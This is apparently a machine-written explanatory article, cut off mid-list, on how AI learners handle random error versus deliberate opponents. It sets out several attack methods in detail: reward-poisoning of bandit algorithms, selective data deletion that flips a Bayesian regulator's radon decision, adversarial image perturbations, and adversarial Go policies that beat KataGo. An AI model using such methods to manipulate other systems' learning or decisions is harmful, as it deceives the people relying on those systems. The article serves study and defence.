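# Noise robustness versus adversarial robustness in how AI agents update beliefs

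## What separates a noisy source from an opponent?

An AI agent is a system that takes in information and acts on it, such as a spam filter or a language model that searches the web and places orders. It can seldom observe what it needs to know directly, so it relies on sensor readings, search results and messages from other agents, some of which are wrong. How it should respond to these errors depends on their cause. A thermometer with a loose contact gives false readings no matter who is using it, while a seller who writes fifty reviews of his own product chooses false reports that will persuade buyers. A method for updating beliefs is robust to noise if it still works despite errors like the thermometer's, and adversarially robust if it still works when someone chooses the errors to defeat it. Many methods that are robust to noise are not adversarially robust.

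Here, a belief is the probability an agent assigns to a hypothesis, or a stored claim that the agent acts on. The term does not imply that the agent has inner experience.

### What a report is worth

Bayes' rule gives the standard account of how evidence should change a probability. Write H for a hypothesis and E for the evidence. If H has probability p, its odds are p/(1−p), and

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

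The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if H is true than if H is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, so independent pieces of evidence add to the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)). Suppose a source is right 80% of the time, whether or not H is true. Its report of H has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which adds 2 to the log-odds in base 2. Five such reports with independent errors add 10, a ratio of 1024 to 1, so an agent that began at even odds should believe H with probability 99.9%.

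It is easy to mistake the reported fact for E. The agent has observed only that a certain source reported it, so E is the report, and the likelihood ratio should be calculated for that event. Giulio D'Agostini works through a small case in *A defense of Columbo* (2010). Someone draws a ball from one of two boxes and names its colour, but first rolls a die and lies if it lands on six. Seeing a white ball directly has a weight of 1.1 on a base-10 logarithmic scale in favour of the first box, while hearing "white" from this witness has a weight of only 0.58. A one-in-six chance of a lie therefore reduces the likelihood ratio from about 13 to 1 to under 4 to 1.

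Reports can mislead even when all of them are true. In the essay *Algorithms of Deception!*, a listener program estimates how often each of four numbers occurs by counting the reports it receives. The number 4 actually occurs one time in sixteen. One reporter program passes on every 4 but only a fifth of everything else, so the listener estimates the frequency of 4 at about a quarter, although every report is true. The listener's error is in its assumption about how the reports were selected. The reports still contain the evidence needed for a correct estimate, since a listener that accounted for the filter could undo it by counting each 4 as a fifth of a report.

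### Noise, opponents and what describes them

Noise, or random error, comes from a process that has no aim and does not respond to the agent. An opponent chooses some or all of the observations in order to produce a wrong belief or a bad action. The mathematician Norbert Wiener drew this distinction in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1954) using two devils from theology. The Augustinian devil is disorder, which may be hard to figure out but does not change once someone has done so. The Manichaean devil plays to win and changes his policy as soon as anyone begins to see through it. A physicist can therefore succeed through his best work, because nature does not exploit his mistakes, while a chess player can lose the game through one careless move.

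Security engineers also distinguish random faults from deliberate attacks. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham argue that designing a protocol, the short exchange of messages by which computers identify one another, for a hostile network is like programming a machine whose answers are subtly wrong at the worst possible moment. They named the more familiar unreliable machine after Murphy, and Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, describes Murphy's computer as one that suffers random errors and mistakes. In one of Anderson and Needham's cases, a British bank wrote each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip without tying it to the account number. A thief changed the account number on his own card, typed his own PIN, and drew money from a stranger's account. Random damage to a strip would hardly ever produce another customer's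 valid number, so tests with damaged cards were unlikely to expose the flaw.

Some cases fall in between, such as Wiener's example of a germ that mutates just when medicine seems to have beaten it, as if on purpose. For an agent, the practical test is whether the source's errors change when the agent changes its method.

Four features describe an opponent, and the seller of the fifty reviews has all of them.

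- **Budget.** The corruption budget is the share or number of observations, sources or agents that the opponent controls. If the product has 200 reviews, the seller's budget is a quarter.
- **Knowledge.** The seller may know the genuine reviews, and may also know that the site ranks products by their average rating. Either kind of knowledge makes the same fifty reviews more effective.
- **Aim.** He wants one particular belief, that the product is good. Other opponents are content with any wrong belief, or with an agent too confused to act.
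- **Timing.** He can post before the genuine buyers or after reading what they wrote, and he can wait for the week when most people shop.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine-learning systems by nearly the same criteria: the stage of the attack and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Attackers' knowledge ranges from "white-box", where they know everything about the system, including its training data, to "black-box", where they know almost nothing and may only be able to send queries. NIST describes capabilities by kind of access, such as control of training data or source code, whereas a statistician would state a percentage. It treats ordinary inaccuracy as outside the field.

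Statisticians put the budget into a formula. The agent wants to learn about a distribution P, but its data come from the mixture

(1 − e)P + eQ,

where e is the share of contamination and Q is whatever produces the bad data. If the contamination is noise, Q may be unknown but it stays put. The agent can check old reports against what turned out to be true, estimate Q, and correct for it. An opponent picks Q. As Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, define the model, the choice of Q may depend both on P and on the algorithm the agent uses. (Stronger opponents also coordinate their bad data, or see the good data first.) A record of past behaviour then proves little, because the opponent can behave well until it matters. The agent has to judge a method by its error under the worst Q that the budget allows; its error under a typical Q no longer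 settles anything. A bound that holds for every opponent within a stated budget is a worst-case guarantee.

The same test can be much less reliable against an opponent than against a noisy source. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, discuss the Rabin–Miller test, a randomised check of whether a number is prime. Each round catches a composite number with at least 75% probability, and the probability is much higher for composites picked at random. But if the number comes from someone who wants a composite to pass, only the 75% minimum is safe to rely on.

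### Five reports that agree

Take again the five reports, each 80% accurate and all in favour of H, with their ratio of 1024 to 1. Now add a 10% chance that a single party who wants H believed wrote every one of them. That party reports H whether or not H is true. For n agreeing reports,

P(reports | H) = 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.1

P(reports | not H) = 0.9 × 0.2ⁿ + 0.1.

This gives 0.82/0.28, or about 2.9, for one report; 0.5608/0.1072, or about 5.2, for three; and 0.3949/0.1003, or about 3.9, for five. The last column below starts from even odds on H.

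| Agreeing reports | Ratio if surely independent | Ratio with a 10% chance of one author | Probability of one author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2.9 | 18% |
| 2 | 16 | 5.0 | 25% |
| 3 | 64 | 5.2 | 30% |
| 4 | 256 | 4.6 | 35% |
| 5 | 1024 | 3.9 | 40% |
| 10 | about 1 million | 2.0 | 67% |
| 20 | about 1 trillion | 1.1 | 95% |

The ratio cannot exceed 10, even if honest sources are perfectly accurate, because the second probability never falls below 0.1. More surprisingly, the ratio starts to fall at the fourth report. If H is false, three honest sources would very rarely all make the same error, so after three agreeing reports there is a 93% probability that the single author wrote them, and the fourth report will agree with probability 0.95. If H is true, honest sources are still the more likely explanation, but they sometimes err, so the fourth report will agree with probability 0.84.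 Since agreement is now slightly more probable if H is false, the fourth report and each agreeing report after it count against H. The ratio falls towards 1, the value at which the reports together provide no evidence about H.

The damage comes much more from the reports' shared author than from the 10% chance of a plant. If each report instead had a separate 10% chance of being a plant, each would be worth 2.9 to 1, and the five together about 215 to 1. D'Agostini is right that ten weak pieces of evidence withstand doubts about testimony better than one strong piece does, but only if the ten are independent.

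Suspicion can also leave an agent less confident than it should be. If all five reports were honest, the suspicious agent stops at a belief of 80% when the evidence justified 99.9%. Wiener warned scientists against this kind of suspicion, because a physicist who treats nature as a cheat spends his time guarding against tricks that nobody will play.

Gunn and colleagues found the same rise and fall in cases with no opponent, only a rare hidden fault. For police line-ups, they took error rates from eyewitness experiments and added a 1% chance that the line-up was so biased that witnesses would pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt then never reached 95%, however many witnesses agreed. Even when only one line-up in ten thousand was biased, ten unanimous witnesses were weaker evidence than three. They connect this with a rule of ancient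 Jewish law under which a defendant went free if all 23 judges found him guilty. The exact curves depend on assumed failure rates, as they concede in the court example, but the shape does not depend on the details.

Striking evidence for a claim can make a reader more confident that it is a trick, if a trick was the more likely explanation from the start. In "Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers", a section of his textbook on probability, the physicist E. T. Jaynes describes a woman who guessed cards correctly about 25% of the time, where chance would give 20%, over a run too long for luck to explain. A reader who thinks deception more probable than telepathy should become more confident of deception after seeing these results, and better results would only strengthen that conclusion.

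So far the suspect behaves in a fixed way, as a hidden fault would, but an opponent can adapt. In the model above, the single author never writes a dissenting report, so four reports for H and one against would clear the sources of suspicion and yield a ratio of 64 to 1, far higher than five reports in favour would. An opponent who knows that the agent reasons this way will plant one dissenting report. The agent can revise its model to allow for planted dissent, and the opponent can then change the mixture again.

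Pilditch, Fries and Lagnado (2019), in *Deception in evidential reasoning*, tested how people reason about deceivers who follow a fixed rule. Their 180 participants read about two police inspectors, each 95% accurate if honest, with a 10% chance that both were working for the mob, knew the truth and always lied. If both inspectors were certain to be honest and named the suspect as the mob's hitman, their reports would favor his guilt by a likelihood ratio of 361 to 1. The 10% chance of deception reduces that to about 8 to 1. When the inspectors contradicted each other, joint deception was impossible, since two perfect liars would tell the same lie. Participants nevertheless put its probability at about 25% on average. This was an error under the rules of the experiment, but it would be more reasonable with real conspirators, who could stage a disagreement. The paper's general probability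 table also allows for a deceiver who sometimes tells the truth to keep his cover.

### Why averaging does not help

The usual remedy for unreliable data is to collect more and average it. This works when the errors are independent, because readings that are too high cancel readings that are too low. If a thermometer's readings are typically off by 1 degree, the average of 100 readings is off by about 0.1 degrees, and the average of 10,000 by about 0.01.

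If an opponent controls a tenth of the readings and reports 5 degrees too much each time, the average moves by e × (mean of Q − mean of P), here half a degree, regardless of the number of readings. With 10,000 readings, the average is still half a degree too high, but the agent's calculated margin of error has shrunk to a hundredth of a degree, so the agent is more confident in the wrong value than before. The opponent can also report errors larger than 5 degrees, and a single extreme reading can move an average by any amount. Removing extreme readings is not always enough. Canonne and colleagues consider a standard test that uses the length of the average to check whether data with many dimensions centre on zero. A single corrupted sample can fool this test even after the analyst has removed the obvious outliers.

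Instruments that no one has tampered with can also share an error, for instance when a factory calibrates a whole batch of thermometers badly. Averaging their readings doesn't remove that error either. But a single comparison with a good thermometer measures it, and the batch won't develop a new error because someone corrected the first.

### The fields that study the problem

Several fields study this question, largely separately. Robust statistics studies how far bad data can move an estimate, and coding theory studies how many altered symbols a message can contain and still be recovered. Part of learning theory bounds a learner's losses when an opponent selects its data. Economists model senders who have a stake in what the receiver does. Distributed computing studies how machines can reach agreement when some of them may behave arbitrarily (a Byzantine fault), for example by sending conflicting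 messages to different machines. Adversarial machine learning studies attacks on trained models and on their training data.

"Robust" means different things in different fields. Canonne and colleagues define robust statistics as the branch that deals with adversarially corrupted data, though statisticians also use the word for methods that still work despite ordinary errors and slightly wrong assumptions. In adversarial machine learning, a robust classifier is usually one that keeps its answer when an attacker makes small changes to the input it is classifying. Decision theorists call a choice robust if its outcome is acceptable under every probability distribution in some set. For Anderson and Needham, robust security means being explicit, with messages that state who is speaking to whom and about what. A spam filter that tolerates mislabelled mail in its training data can thus count as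 robust in one literature even if a spammer can get past it by changing a few words.

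## How far can an opponent steer a learner built for random error?

A spammer who can change only a few words of a message will change the ones that most affect the filter's decision, whereas typing errors hit those words only by chance. Opponents have the same advantage over learners with much better guarantees against random error, and researchers have measured it for bandit algorithms, Bayesian models and image classifiers. In each case, a small change is enough to mislead the learner because the opponent can make it where the learner's conclusion is most sensitive.

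### Spoiling a few early rewards

In a bandit problem, an agent chooses repeatedly among several options, called arms. Each arm gives rewards that vary at random around an average the agent does not know. A news site faces this problem when it decides which article to show and counts clicks as rewards. The agent has to spend some rounds on arms that look poor, because a good arm may have given low rewards by chance. Its regret is the reward it loses by not choosing the best arm every time.

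UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", is a standard rule for this problem. The agent tries each arm once. After that, in round t, it gives arm i the score

average reward from arm i so far + 3σ√(log t / Nᵢ)

and chooses the arm with the highest score. Here σ is the size of the noise, Nᵢ is the number of times the agent has tried arm i, and the logarithm is natural. The second term is a bonus for lack of information. It shrinks each time the agent tries the arm and grows slowly while the agent neglects it, so an arm with an unlucky start gets another chance. Under random noise the rule wastes very few rounds. If the better of two arms pays 0.1 more on average and σ is 0.1, the worse arm's bonus falls below that gap after about 145 tries in ten million rounds.

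In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) placed an attacker between the agent and its rewards. He sees which arm the agent chose and the reward it produced, and he can subtract from that reward before passing it on, but he does not know the arms' true average rewards. He wants the agent to choose one inferior arm, the target, in almost every round, while keeping the total of his changes small.

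The attacker leaves the target arm's rewards alone, because raising them would lead the agent to choose that arm nearly always, and the attacker would have to alter the reward each time. Instead, whenever the agent tries another arm, the attacker subtracts just enough from the reward to push that arm's average below the target's by a fixed margin, plus an allowance for sampling error. A good bandit algorithm soon avoids arms that seem to give low rewards, so the attacker seldom has to act again. An algorithm that is better at avoiding poor arms therefore requires less tampering. Jun and colleagues proved that over T rounds, both the total amount by which the attacker alters rewards and the number of times the agent strays from the target grow only like log T.

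They also simulated the attack on UCB with two arms and ten million rounds. UCB chose the inferior arm, which was the attacker's target, in all but 2 rounds. Without the attack it chose that arm 156 times, close to the 145 calculated above. Another common rule, epsilon-greedy, usually picks the arm with the best average and occasionally one at random. It chose the target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without.

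The attack is cheap because it comes early, when each average rests on very few rewards. Suppose the agent has tried the better arm twice, and the attacker has pushed its average down to a distance D below the target's. The agent will return to it only when the bonus has grown to about D, which takes until round

t = exp(2D² / 9σ²).

With σ = 0.1, a distance of 0.5 keeps the agent away from the better arm for about 260 rounds, and a distance of 0.86 keeps it away for almost 14 million. To create the larger distance, the attacker must lower the average of two rewards from 0.1 to −0.86, a total reduction of about 1.9. The agent then loses about a million in reward over ten million rounds. If the attacker had waited until the agent had tried the better arm a thousand times, the same total reduction would have lowered that arm's average by only 0.002.

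Random noise could not do this, because the average of two uncorrupted rewards has a standard deviation of 0.07, and a shortfall of 0.96 would be more than thirteen standard deviations. The bonus grows just fast enough to correct errors of the size that chance produces, so an attacker needs to cause only one larger error.

How cheap can the attack become? If the agent tries an arm c times in all, the attacker must hold its average about 3σ√(log T / c) below the target's. With Δ for the arm's true advantage, his total cost is about

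c × (Δ + 3σ√(log T / c)) = cΔ + 3σ√(c log T),

which is smallest when c is small. An attacker who knows T in advance can make one large change per arm at the start and pay on the order of √(log T). Jun and colleagues left open whether he could do as well without knowing T. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, showed that he can, by enlarging the main part of the margin by 10% each time the agent comes back to an arm. The agent then returns so rarely that the total cost stays near √(log T). Zuo also proved a lower bound of the same order, so no attack on UCB can be much cheaper. In practical terms the cost hardly depends on the horizon: going from ten million rounds to a hundred trillion raises √(log T) by 41%.

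An attacker has to alter rewards more to steer epsilon-greedy. It keeps trying arms at random however bad they look, and the attacker has to corrupt the rewards from those trials too. Zuo found that any successful attack must change the rewards by a total of at least order log T. That is still very little over T rounds, and bandit methods that tolerate a stated amount of corruption need a different design.

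These results assume that the attacker can subtract any amount from a reward. Jun and colleagues concede that bounded or discrete rewards need a separate analysis. On a news site, for example, the attacker can erase a click but cannot turn it into a reward of −2. He also needs access to the rewards before they reach the agent, which is plausible in large systems where one machine chooses the article and another later matches clicks to it.

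### Deleting true observations

Against a Bayesian model, an opponent does not need to falsify anything. Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, considered an attacker who can only delete genuine observations or enter them more than once. He gives each observation Xᵢ a weight wᵢ, which is 0 if he deletes it, 1 if he leaves it alone and 2 or more if he repeats it. With θ for the unknown quantities, the analyst who uses the altered data obtains the weighted posterior

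P(θ | X, w) ∝ P(θ) × P(X₁ | θ)^w₁ × … × P(Xₙ | θ)^wₙ.

On a log scale, each observation adds wᵢ log P(Xᵢ | θ) to the log of the prior, just as each independent report adds to the log-odds. The corruption budget is the number of deletions and extra copies.

The attacker wants to know which observations to remove. Let h(θ) be whatever he wants to shift, such as the size of an effect, and write E[h] for its average under the weighted posterior. A small increase in wᵢ raises the probability of those values of θ that fit Xᵢ better than average and lowers the probability of the others. Differentiating the formula gives

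∂E[h] / ∂wᵢ = Cov(h(θ), log P(Xᵢ | θ)),

where the covariance is also taken under the weighted posterior. An observation with a large positive covariance holds h up, and deleting it lets h fall. Analysts usually approximate a posterior by drawing random samples of θ, and the attacker can estimate every covariance from samples of the same kind. He should recompute them as he goes, because each deletion changes the posterior and so changes which observation matters most.

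The attack by Carreau and colleagues requires a complete target posterior. *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) shows that an attacker can instead target the posterior average of a single function h, and therefore a decision. A Bayesian chooses the action with the highest expected utility, so when there are two actions, the attacker sets h to the difference between their utilities and tries to change the sign of its average.

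Their example uses a survey of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 homes across 85 Minnesota counties. A regulator must decide whether to require protective work in a new Lake County home before anyone has measured its radon. The work costs 2,000. Doing nothing carries a health cost of 700 for each unit of radon, up to a cap. With all the data, the expected health cost is 2,188, so the regulator should require the work. A developer who wants to avoid the work may delete homes from the survey, but only those outside Lake County.

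Deleting seven homes, 0.76% of the data, lowers the expected cost to 1,976 and reverses the decision. Deleting homes in other counties can change the prediction for Lake County because the model is hierarchical. It estimates each county's radon level partly from the others, which improves estimates for counties with few homes. Naveiro and colleagues attribute about 173 of the fall to a lower predicted level for Lake County and about 46 to a smaller estimated scatter between homes. The effect of scatter may explain why the attack deleted two homes in Carver County with low readings. The model works with the logarithm of radon, so more scatter raises the expected amount of radon even if the average logarithm stays the same.

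The result of seven homes in 919 applies to a fairly close decision. Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because the two costs were originally only 9% apart. Six deletions bring the costs level without reversing the decision, and a county where the costs lay far apart would need more. The result also assumes that the attacker knows the data, the model and the regulator's utilities.

Suppose an analyst averages 919 readings that follow a bell curve. Deleting seven at random typically moves the average by 0.09 of its standard error. An attacker who deletes the seven highest moves it by about 0.64, roughly seven times as much. This advantage grows with the sample size if the attacker always deletes the same share from the top, because more data does not reduce the shift, just as it did not with the falsified thermometer readings.

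Naveiro and colleagues compared the optimised attack with cruder ones on a survey of zinc in the soil at 152 sites along the river Meuse. In the full data, frequent flooding goes with more zinc, with an estimated effect of 0.42 and a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.66. Deleting the 20 sites that individually give the most support to this effect lowers the estimate to 0.27 and leaves the whole interval above zero. The optimised attack also deletes 20 sites, only 8 of them from that list, and lowers the estimate to about 0.05, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.30. It lowers the estimate further because it accounts for the sites' combined effect, which depends on the other variables and on where the sites are. An attack that ranked the sites by their covariances only once never brought the estimate to zero, even with 40 deletions.

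The attacker can also try to increase the analyst's uncertainty. In a simulated regression with 200 observations, 100 deletions and copies raised the variance of one estimate from 0.014 to more than 0.2 while moving its mean by at most about 0.15. That is many changes for a dataset this size, but an opponent who only wants to prevent a decision might find the method convenient.

Every remaining home in the Minnesota survey is real and its reading is correct, so an auditor who revisited all 912 would find nothing wrong. The regulator makes the same mistake as the listener who received only selected true reports, which is to use a likelihood that doesn't account for someone having chosen the data. Posteriors that limit the influence of any one observation reduce the effect of each deletion, though they are somewhat less precise. An analyst can also run the attack on his own data to find out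 how few deletions would change the conclusion.

### Why a chosen perturbation can be so small

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. For example, a classifier may mislabel an altered picture of a cat that still looks like a cat to a person. This kind of attack exploits what the classifier has already learned, whereas the attacks on bandits and Bayesian models interfere with the learning itself.

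A linear classifier shows why an attacker has an advantage over random noise. It multiplies each input, such as the brightness of a pixel, by a weight, adds up the results and classifies by the sign of the total. Suppose it has 10,000 inputs with weights of +1 or −1. If noise raises or lowers every input by one unit at random, most of the effects cancel, and the total typically moves by √10,000 = 100. An attacker who knows the weights can shift every input by one unit in the harmful direction, so the effects add up and the total moves by 10,000. The attacker can therefore match the typical effect of the noise by changing each input by only 0.01 units.

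The general rule follows from the geometry. The inputs on which the classifier changes its answer form a flat boundary. Suppose an image lies at distance d from it. The shortest harmful perturbation goes straight towards the boundary and has length d. Random noise with standard deviation σ in each of n inputs has a length of about σ√n, but the part of it that points towards the boundary has a standard deviation of only σ, however large n is. Noise therefore causes an error when a normal variable exceeds d/σ. Call that ratio z. Then

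length of the noise / length of the chosen perturbation = σ√n / d = √n / z.

With 10,000 inputs, the noise must be 100 times longer than the chosen perturbation to cause an error 16% of the time (z = 1). It must be 43 times longer to cause an error 1% of the time, and 21 times longer to cause one error in a million.

Testing with random noise reveals little about how well a classifier resists an attacker. Suppose engineers improve a classifier until its error rate at the same noise level falls from 1% to one in a million. Errors are now ten thousand times rarer, but z has risen only from 2.3 to 4.8, so an attacker needs a perturbation only about twice as long.

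Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, proved a related bound. If the noise comes uniformly from a ball of radius r around the image, the probability that it crosses a flat boundary at distance d is at most

½ × (1 − d²/r²)^(n/2).

For a small colour image with 3,072 inputs and a radius ten times the distance, this is about one in ten million. They then tested real neural networks. For each image whose classification a chosen perturbation could flip, they tried 2,000 random perturbations, up to a stated multiple of the chosen one's length. The results below are for test images. For the first three datasets, they are medians over two-class classifiers.

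| Images | Inputs | Flipped by a chosen perturbation | Of those, flipped by any of 2,000 random ones, up to 5 times as long | Up to 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 53% | 13% | 57% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77% | 5% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | 90% | 2.6% | 41% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 network | 150,528 | 94% | not computed | 2.5% |

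The gap is large but smaller than the bound implies. At one chance in ten million per try, 2,000 tries should almost never flip a CIFAR-10 image, but they flipped 41% of the vulnerable ones. Either real boundaries bend towards the images, or the attack did not find the nearest error. The flat model is not far off in terms of distance, though. It predicts a z of 5.5, and one error in 2,000 corresponds to a z of 3.3.

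### One cause or two?

Engineers want to know whether one repair can reduce both the errors caused by random noise and those caused by an opponent. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that both have the same cause. Any classifier that makes some errors under noise has a region of wrong answers, and in many dimensions even a small region must come close to most noisy images. Suppose Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes an error with probability μ. A theorem that holds for a boundary of any shape then implies that at least half of the noisy images lie within zσ of an error, where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. The median distance to an error is largest when the boundary is flat.

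The theorem concerns images that already contain noise, so Ford and colleagues tested clean images by measurement. For each image, they found the level of added noise at which the model misclassified it 1% of the time, searched for the nearest error, and compared its distance with the flat-boundary formula's prediction. For most images, the two distances were close. On this view, adversarial examples need no special explanation, because they are about as far from the clean image as one would expect from the error rate under noise.

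Ford and colleagues' experiments with training partly support the same conclusion. Adversarial training, in which engineers attack the classifier during training and teach it the right answers, also reduced errors under noise, and training on noisy images gave some protection against attacks. Several published defences that had turned out not to work also brought no improvement under noise, so noise is an easy first test of a new defence. But on images with the most severe loss of contrast, an adversarially trained classifier was right 55% of the time, compared with 85% for an ordinary one. On handwritten digits, adversarial training protected against small attacks but brought no improvement under noise.

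Sutton and colleagues are less optimistic about training with noise. When they trained networks on noisy CIFAR-10 images, accuracy fell sharply, with no significant drop in vulnerability to attack. Neither group found that training with noise makes a classifier secure.

More recent measurements show how few perturbations cause these failures. In *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, Rossolini (2026) drew random perturbations of the same overall size as a successful attack, biased slightly towards the attack's direction. On ImageNet, a strong attack on a ResNet-50 network succeeded for every image, while noise biased towards it caused errors only 1.5% of the time. A simpler attack succeeded on 93% of images, and noise biased towards it caused errors 9% of the time. The stronger attack therefore found errors that random noise is less likely to cause. Rossolini also tried up to 700,000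 fully random perturbations per image, which changed the classification of far fewer images than the attacks did until the perturbations became large.

A single cause could still explain these results, because a flat boundary would produce a similar gap. An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 inputs, and noise with the lean that Rossolini used has only about 5% of its length in the direction of the attack, so most of this noise would miss a flat boundary too. The measurements show that the two kinds of failure occur at very different rates, which both sides accept. The exceptions that Ford and colleagues report are better evidence of separate causes, because in those cases a repair for one kind of failure either didn't help with the other or made it worse.

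In Rossolini's results, when the noise leaned only very slightly towards the attack, the network failed most on images where its confidence was already low, and its confident answers nearly always survived. With a much stronger lean, confident answers failed too. Acting only on confident classifications therefore gives an agent real protection from noise but much less from an opponent.

### Defences and the next attack

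Engineers mostly defend classifiers in one of two ways, and *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) describes the weakness of each. Randomised smoothing averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of the input, which removes small pockets of error. But for anything more complicated than a linear classifier, enough noise to remove the pockets also introduces many new errors. Adversarial training protects against the attacks used in training, but a new kind of attack may still succeed.

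The game of Go tests how much this matters for a very strong system. KataGo, a program that learned largely by playing against itself, became far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was not a good Go player in general. It steered the game towards large ring-shaped groups of stones, whose safety KataGo misjudged. Human experts could learn this strategy and beat KataGo unaided. The opponent changes no data and makes only legal moves, but it chooses which positions KataGo has to judge, and it chooses ones that seldom arise in normal games between strong players.

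Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024): training on hand-made examples of such positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but none withstood an opponent newly trained against the defended program. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were new versions of the same ring-shaped trap.

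## How much corrupted evidence can any method survive?

A better defence for KataGo may still be possible, even though earlier ones failed. For some simpler problems, however, mathematicians have proved that no method can work once an opponent controls a certain share of the evidence, even with unlimited data and computing power. Methods can tolerate much more random error, though that tolerance also has a limit.

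| Task | Random error the agent can tolerate | Share at which an opponent makes the task impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering a long message from its bits | Any rate of flipped bits except 50% | 25% of the bits |
| Learning a yes-or-no rule to within 10% error | Any rate of wrong labels below 50% | About 9% of the examples |
| Working out the state of a system from its sensors | Some noise in every sensor | Half of the sensors |

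### Messages

Suppose a sender turns a message into a long string of bits, and some of the bits flip on the way to the receiver. The capacity of this channel is the largest number of message bits per transmitted bit that any code can convey with a risk of error that vanishes as the string grows. If each bit flips independently with probability p, the capacity is

1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

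H(p) measures the receiver's uncertainty about whether a given bit flipped. At p = 0.5 the capacity is zero, because the received bits are independent of the ones sent. At any other rate some information gets through. A channel that flips 90% of the bits is as good as one that flips 10%, since the receiver can flip every bit it gets.

An opponent with a budget of the same size can do more damage. Langberg, Jaggi and Dey (2009), in *Binary Causal-Adversary Channels*, studied a causal opponent, who must decide whether to flip each bit before he sees the next. He knows the code but not the message. They proved that he can hold the rate of reliable communication to at most 1 − 4p, and to zero once p reaches 0.25.

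They call his attack "wait-and-push". Suppose the sender transmits 1,000 bits and the opponent may flip 200 of them.

1. He lets the first 200 bits pass. If the sender is trying to convey more than 200 bits of message, these cannot settle which message it is, so many messages remain possible.
2. He picks one of the remaining messages at random. The last 800 bits of two messages typically differ in about 400 places, and no code can keep a large number of messages further apart than that.
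3. Wherever his chosen message differs from the true one, he flips the transmitted bit with probability one half. This takes about 200 flips.

The received string now lies midway between the two messages, and the receiver cannot tell which one the sender sent. With 250 flips the opponent does not need to wait, because two messages of 1,000 bits differ in about 500 places and 250 flips take one halfway to the other.

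In *Upper Bounds on the Capacity of Binary Channels with Causal Adversaries*, Dey, Jaggi and colleagues (2012) found a stronger attack, in which the opponent also flips a few bits at random while he waits. With a budget of 200 flips, he does best to spend about 24 on the first 295 bits and the rest on the last 705, which leaves the receiver able to recover at most 176 bits of message. In *A characterization of the capacity of online (causal) binary channels*, Chen, Jaggi and Langberg (2014) proved that codes exist which convey as much as this attack allows, so no causal attack can do more damage.

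| Share of bits flipped | Message bits per 1,000 sent, random flips | Message bits per 1,000 sent, causal opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 714 | 714 |
| 15% | 390 | 352 |
| 20% | 278 | 176 |
| 25% | 189 | 0 |
| 40% | 29 | 0 |

With a budget of up to about 8%, the opponent can do no better than flip bits at random. Above that, the capacity falls linearly with the budget p and is about 0.88 × (1 − 4p).

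Zero capacity means that the opponent can block messages whose length grows in proportion to the string sent, but a short message can still get through. For example, a sender who only has to answer yes or no can repeat the answer 1,000 times, and a majority vote recovers it even if the opponent flips 499 of the copies.

The capacity also depends on what the opponent can see. If he sees the whole string before flipping up to 20% of its bits, the receiver can count on somewhere between 29 and 176 message bits per 1,000 sent. Chen and colleagues note that an opponent who knows the code but sees none of the string does no more harm than random noise.

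### Labelled examples

The gap is wider when an agent learns a rule from examples, as a spam filter does from messages that people have marked as spam or wanted. Suppose each label is wrong with probability η, independently of everything else. A rule disagrees with a label either because the label is right and the rule is wrong, or because the label is wrong and the rule is right. If the rule's true error rate is R, its rate of disagreement with the labels is therefore

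(1 − η)R + η(1 − R) = η + (1 − 2η)R.

As long as η is below one half, the expected disagreement rate rises with R, so the rule with the fewest expected disagreements is also the most accurate. If 40% of labels are wrong, a filter with 5% error disagrees with 41% of them and a filter with 15% error disagrees with 43%. The noise shrinks the gap between the filters from ten percentage points to two, but the more accurate filter still disagrees less.

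The learner needs more examples to see the smaller gap. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, proves that if the true rule is among K candidates, the learner can pick the candidate that disagrees with the fewest labels and have an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that it has at least

2 ln(2K/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

examples. For 1,000 candidates, a target error of 10% and 95% confidence, this comes to about 2,100 examples when there is hardly any noise, 53,000 when 40% of labels are wrong and 5.3 million when 49% are. The learner can even estimate the noise rate from its data, because the true rule disagrees with a share η of the labels.

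In the malicious noise model, an opponent has probability η of getting to replace each example, and he chooses both the new input and its label. Diochnos presents Kearns and Li's argument that no learner can guarantee an error below ε if η is at least ε/(1 + ε). For a target error of 10%, the limit on η is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%.

The argument works by making two different truths produce identical data. Suppose newsletters make up 10% of all mail. One rule treats them as spam and another treats them as wanted, and the two rules agree about everything else. One of them is correct, but the learner does not know which. Whenever the opponent gets a chance, he inserts a newsletter with the wrong label. The learner then receives

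- other mail, correctly labelled, with probability (1 − η) × 0.9;
- newsletters with the right label, with probability (1 − η) × 0.1;
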